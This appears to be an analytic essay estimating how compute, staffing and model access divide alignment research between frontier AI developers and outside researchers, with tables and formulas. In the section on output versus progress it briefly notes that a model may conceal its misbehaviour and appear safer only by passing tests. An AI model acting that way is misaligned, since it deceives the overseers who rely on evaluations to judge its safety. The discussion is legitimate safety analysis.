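Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing power five companies used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

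| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the three frontier developers add up to about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operating total at roughly 16 million, so the three used about 28% of it. Outsiders could in principle rent some of the rest.

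Outside groups may find it harder to keep up with the developers' computing power. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total, and their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, because growth at that rate would eventually require a much larger chip industry. The price of an hour on an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in 2026, which hurts a small nonprofit more than a company with fast-growing revenue.

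### How much of it goes to alignment

Most of the developers' compute goes to serving customers and making models more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to report how a developer divides its compute. Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

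This gives a rough budget. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If half of that went to research and development, as at OpenAI in 2025, safety work would get $1.2 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the same percentages would give its safety work $1.5 billion. There is no comparable spending figure for Google DeepMind, but its computing power was between the other two companies' at the end of 2025, so the three together might spend about $4 billion a year on compute for safety research.

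Nobody publishes a total for outside researchers' spending on computing. If each of the 519 people on McAleese's list of outside technical staff had the same computing budget as a MATS fellow, $2,000 a week, for a full year, they would spend $54 million, and the developers would have about 75 times as much. If Resolution, the best-funded new nonprofit, added $50 million a year, the ratio would fall to about 40. Many university researchers aren't on McAleese's list, so the true ratio could be lower.

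The 6% is for one week at one company, and other papers' assumptions are only loosely similar. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, which makes safety about 9% of research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses an invented example in which safety-type research gets 4% of all compute, or 6% of research compute. It counts any project that also makes models more capable as capabilities research, so learning from human feedback wouldn't qualify as safety.

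Some safety compute may prevent accidents but doesn't produce alignment research. OpenAI's new monitoring of its own systems, for example, adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

The $4 billion also includes training runs and other experiments, while *K* is about inference. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute in the same week in July. If the same share applied to safety research at all three developers, they would spend about $490 million a year on AI-driven work, nine times the outsiders' $54 million, assuming that outsiders spend their whole budget on agents.

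Spending per person gives another estimate. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth, so the average was at least $940. A MATS fellow has $400 per working day for all computing, so the average OpenAI researcher used at least 2.4 times as much. Epoch AI found that agent spending by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. Three more doublings would raise the ratio to 19 if outside budgets stayed the same. With 0.33 to 0.7 inside researchers for every outside one, *K* would be between 6 and 13.

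These estimates range from 6 to 75, without allowing for better models. At *a* = 0.5 and *H* = 0.33, the inside share would be between 59% and 83%. The evidence on compute therefore supports an inside majority if agents and people have equal weight, but it doesn't establish a *K* of 40.

### The advantage of a better model

Outside researchers can pay to use the developers' models once they are released, so their main disadvantage is that employees get each model earlier. Agent spending by OpenAI's researchers rose sharply in late July 2026, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when employees got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model had been released by the time Willison wrote on 6 September, so if the guess is right, employees had it at most about six weeks before outside researchers.

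The developers' head start may grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models, and that the debate includes whether to keep future models for internal use only. If that happened, outsiders would have to work with older or open-weight models.

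How far behind open-weight models are depends on the test:

| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Same index, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

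The first two rows come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and the others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Raschka measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, and warned that developers may have reached it earlier with private models.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Alignment researchers often study behaviour that no public benchmark covers, so the longer estimate may be more relevant to their work.

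Converting a lag into a multiplier requires another assumption, about how quickly models improve. If the work that the best model does per unit of compute doubled every six months, a head start of six weeks would multiply that work by 1.2, three months by 1.4 and ten months by 3.2. A three-month head start would be enough to make the two sides equal at *a* = 0.5 and *H* = 0.7, even if they spent the same on compute.

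A multiplier doesn't work for tasks that only the newer model can do, because outsiders can't catch up on those with any amount of compute. So far, however, even the newest released models can't replace research staff. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). That makes a value of *a* near zero implausible for now.

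### The case for concentration

People who expect research to become concentrated start from how easy it is to copy an AI researcher. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how numerous copies could run in parallel around the clock, given enough compute. A company would then spend more of its research budget on chips and less on salaries. Chan and colleagues warn that if fewer human researchers are needed, fewer people could end up controlling AI development.

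For alignment research, the argument is that outsiders' main strength today is their greater number, which automation makes less important. The developers have the most compute, get each new model first, and choose what to automate. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that the same system could do alignment research. By its own measurements, the company already has a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

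*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* opposes this outcome and describes a "permissioned frontier" that scientists can reach only by joining one of a few private companies. The essay argues that universities are essentially unable to use the state-of-the-art systems built on their own research. This overstates the problem for released models, which universities can pay to use, but they are essentially unable to train such models themselves.

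Some policies meant to make AI safer would also raise the developers' share of alignment research. Gan notes proposals to move compute into safety research while development slows, and an earlier call by Yoshua Bengio and others to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If developers raised the share of their compute used for safety from 6% to a third, *K* would rise from 40 to 222. At *a* = 0.5 and *H* = 0.7, the inside share of alignment research would rise from 84% to 93%.

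This could still be worth doing. In one of Gan's scenarios, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, but moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, reduces that to 51%. Those numbers come from assumed risks and are not a forecast, but they show why someone might want more alignment research even if nearly all the extra work happened inside developers. A slowdown would also give outsiders time to catch up on models.

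The weakest step in the argument is assuming that developers will use their compute for alignment. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that also serves customers, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips given to an alignment team could have earned money instead. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received most of the compute the company had promised it.

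In a more recent case, OpenAI limited where its Astra model could run in August 2026, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that work was safety research, so although the case shows that researchers quickly find new uses for freed compute, it doesn't show that they use it for alignment.

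### The case against concentration

One counterargument is that cheap agents let a small team do work that used to take a large one. The creator of the software agent OpenClaw ran 100 agents for $1.3 million a month, or $13,000 each, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. With some optimisation, each would cost about $3,000. A MATS fellow's computing budget of roughly $8,700 a month would cover about two-thirds of the cost of one agent at $13,000, or nearly three agents at $3,000.

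Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per word as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights, so outsiders can also run it on their own or rented chips.

But cheaper agents help both sides. If the price halves for everyone, developers and outsiders can each run twice as many agents, and *K* stays the same. Outsiders would produce much more alignment research than they do now, but their share of the total would not change. Their share would rise only if cheap agents were worth more to a group that has few of them than to a company that already has thousands.

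The second counterargument is that outsiders can buy the models they need. Parekh puts the price of a 36-hour research run of 31 million tokens at about $1,250, which even a small nonprofit can afford. Outside groups can also improve their scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With good scaffolding, they might get as much from a released model as a developer gets from its next model with less work on scaffolding. An organisation that built scaffolding for many small groups would spread the cost, and a developer has little reason to do this for other people's projects.

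Outside researchers who buy access to models depend on the seller, though. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could give worse answers, without telling them, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Many alignment experiments involve training models, so the policy could have affected them too. Open-weight models protect outsiders against the worst case, but they are several months behind the frontier.

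Philanthropists could also give much more. If developers spend $4 billion a year on compute, outsiders would need to spend between $1.3 billion and $2.8 billion, depending on the headcount, to match their research output at *a* = 0.5. Each year, that would be eight to eighteen times Resolution's entire $160 million grant. If outsiders spent only $500 million a year, the inside share would still fall from 83% to 62% with the lower headcount.

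The essay on concentration proposes something larger, an open "research commons" with frontier-scale compute that governments, philanthropists and companies would fund. It acknowledges that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest developers' budgets, but predicts that scarcity would push researchers towards methods the developers overlook. This argument concerns the variety of research, so it would hold even if the developers' share of output rose.

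### If human judgement is the bottleneck

The most serious objection to the formula is that Cobb–Douglas lets compute replace people without limit. At *a* = 0.5, a side that loses three quarters of its researchers can maintain its output by using four times as much compute. That can't be right if somebody still has to choose the questions and check the answers.

An alternative formula makes compute a poor substitute for people:

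1 / *R* = *a* / *H* + (1 − *a*) / *K*

As *K* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, and *R* approaches *H* / *a*. With *a* = 0.5, the developers' output cannot exceed 2*H* times the outsiders', however much compute they have. The table compares the two formulas at *a* = 0.5.

| *K* | *H* = 0.7, compute replaces people | *H* = 0.7, poor substitutes | *H* = 0.33, compute replaces people | *H* = 0.33, poor substitutes |
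|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 54% | 54% | 38% |
| 40 | 84% | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| 400 | 94% | 58% | 92% | 40% |

When compute is a poor substitute for human judgement, a hundredfold increase in *K* raises developers' share of research by only two to four percentage points. If developers employ a quarter of alignment researchers, outsiders still do most of the research, even when developers have 400 times as much effective compute. The argument about concentration therefore depends at least as much on how well agents can replace human judgement as on how much compute developers have.

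OpenAI's data support the second formula for now. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each day of human work, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Over six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

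Human review could also become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review. A company that also employs fewer researchers has fewer people to do it. An outside group with 30 experienced people and 100 agents might then produce more trustworthy research than a developer's team of ten people with 10,000 agents.

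Although a shortage of human judgement favours outsiders, a shortage of computing power for experiments favours developers, who have more of it. Estimates vary widely of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five times and says that another group's forecasting model seems to imply eight. It reads Anthropic's own claim as implying about 40, and disputes it. The higher the number, the more something other than labour limits research. In AI development, much of that limit comes from computing power for experiments.

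The first formula would become more accurate if agents learned to do conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating this research well would approximately solve alignment, because the automated researchers could then prepare the automation of everything else. At that point, it would matter less who did the remaining research than whether people were right to trust the agents.

### More papers may not mean more progress

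Both formulas measure output, and much of the extra output may be worth little. An agent can test 100 small variations on a training method in a few days, and a count of papers or experiments would include them all. If each side does its most promising projects first, value might grow only with the square root of output. With *H* = 0.7, *K* = 40 and *a* = 0.5, the developers' lead under the first formula would then fall from 5.3 to 2.3, and their share from 84% to 70%.

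In safety research, more output can also hide a lack of progress. Chan and colleagues note that a model may try to conceal its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method has made the model safer or only better at passing the test. Thousands of automated experiments that rely on a bad test could all be misleading.

Cotton-Barratt argues that a large supply of automated experiments makes it more urgent to specify what they should measure. Outside groups are relatively strong in this kind of conceptual work. For example, a small nonprofit might show that a popular honesty benchmark rewards evasive answers. This could keep developers from wasting thousands of agent-hours, but it would count as only one paper in a tally of research output.

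The difference can also favour the developers. OpenAI's products have about a billion users, so a modest improvement to how the company trains its models could do more good than many outside papers that nobody applies. Developers can also make their findings more valuable by publishing them for outsiders to build on. This would increase the amount of outside research even as the developers' share grew.

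### Observations to look for in 2027

Better data may be available soon. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. The reports would include short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research, so that readers could estimate how much was alignment research. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own measurements. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties could start with public estimates of headcounts and compute use.

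The thresholds in this table are rough, but they would help tell the two cases apart.

| What to watch | Would favour concentration | Would favour outsiders keeping their share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' compute for safety | Stays near 6% of research or rises, while total compute keeps growing fast | Falls well below 6% as customers and capability research compete for chips |
| Outside computing budgets | Remain in the tens of millions of dollars a year | Reach several hundred million |
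| Internal models | Developers keep their best models private for six months or longer | Developers release them within weeks or give outside researchers early access |
| Open-weight models | Fall more than ten months behind on private tests | Stay three or four months behind |
| Major automated alignment results | Depend on unreleased models | Small outside groups repeat or improve on them |
| Human help with long tasks | Agents rarely need it | Agents still need it in about half of successful tasks |
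| Checked findings per inside researcher | Rise along with agent spending | Barely rise, although agent spending keeps doubling |

Checked findings per researcher would be the most useful of these, because they bear on whether compute can replace people. A developer could collect them by having the same reviewers check random samples of alignment projects from before and after its staff began using agents heavily. If spending on agents had grown tenfold but checked findings per researcher had grown by only 10%, the second formula would be more accurate, and the developers' lead in compute would matter much less.
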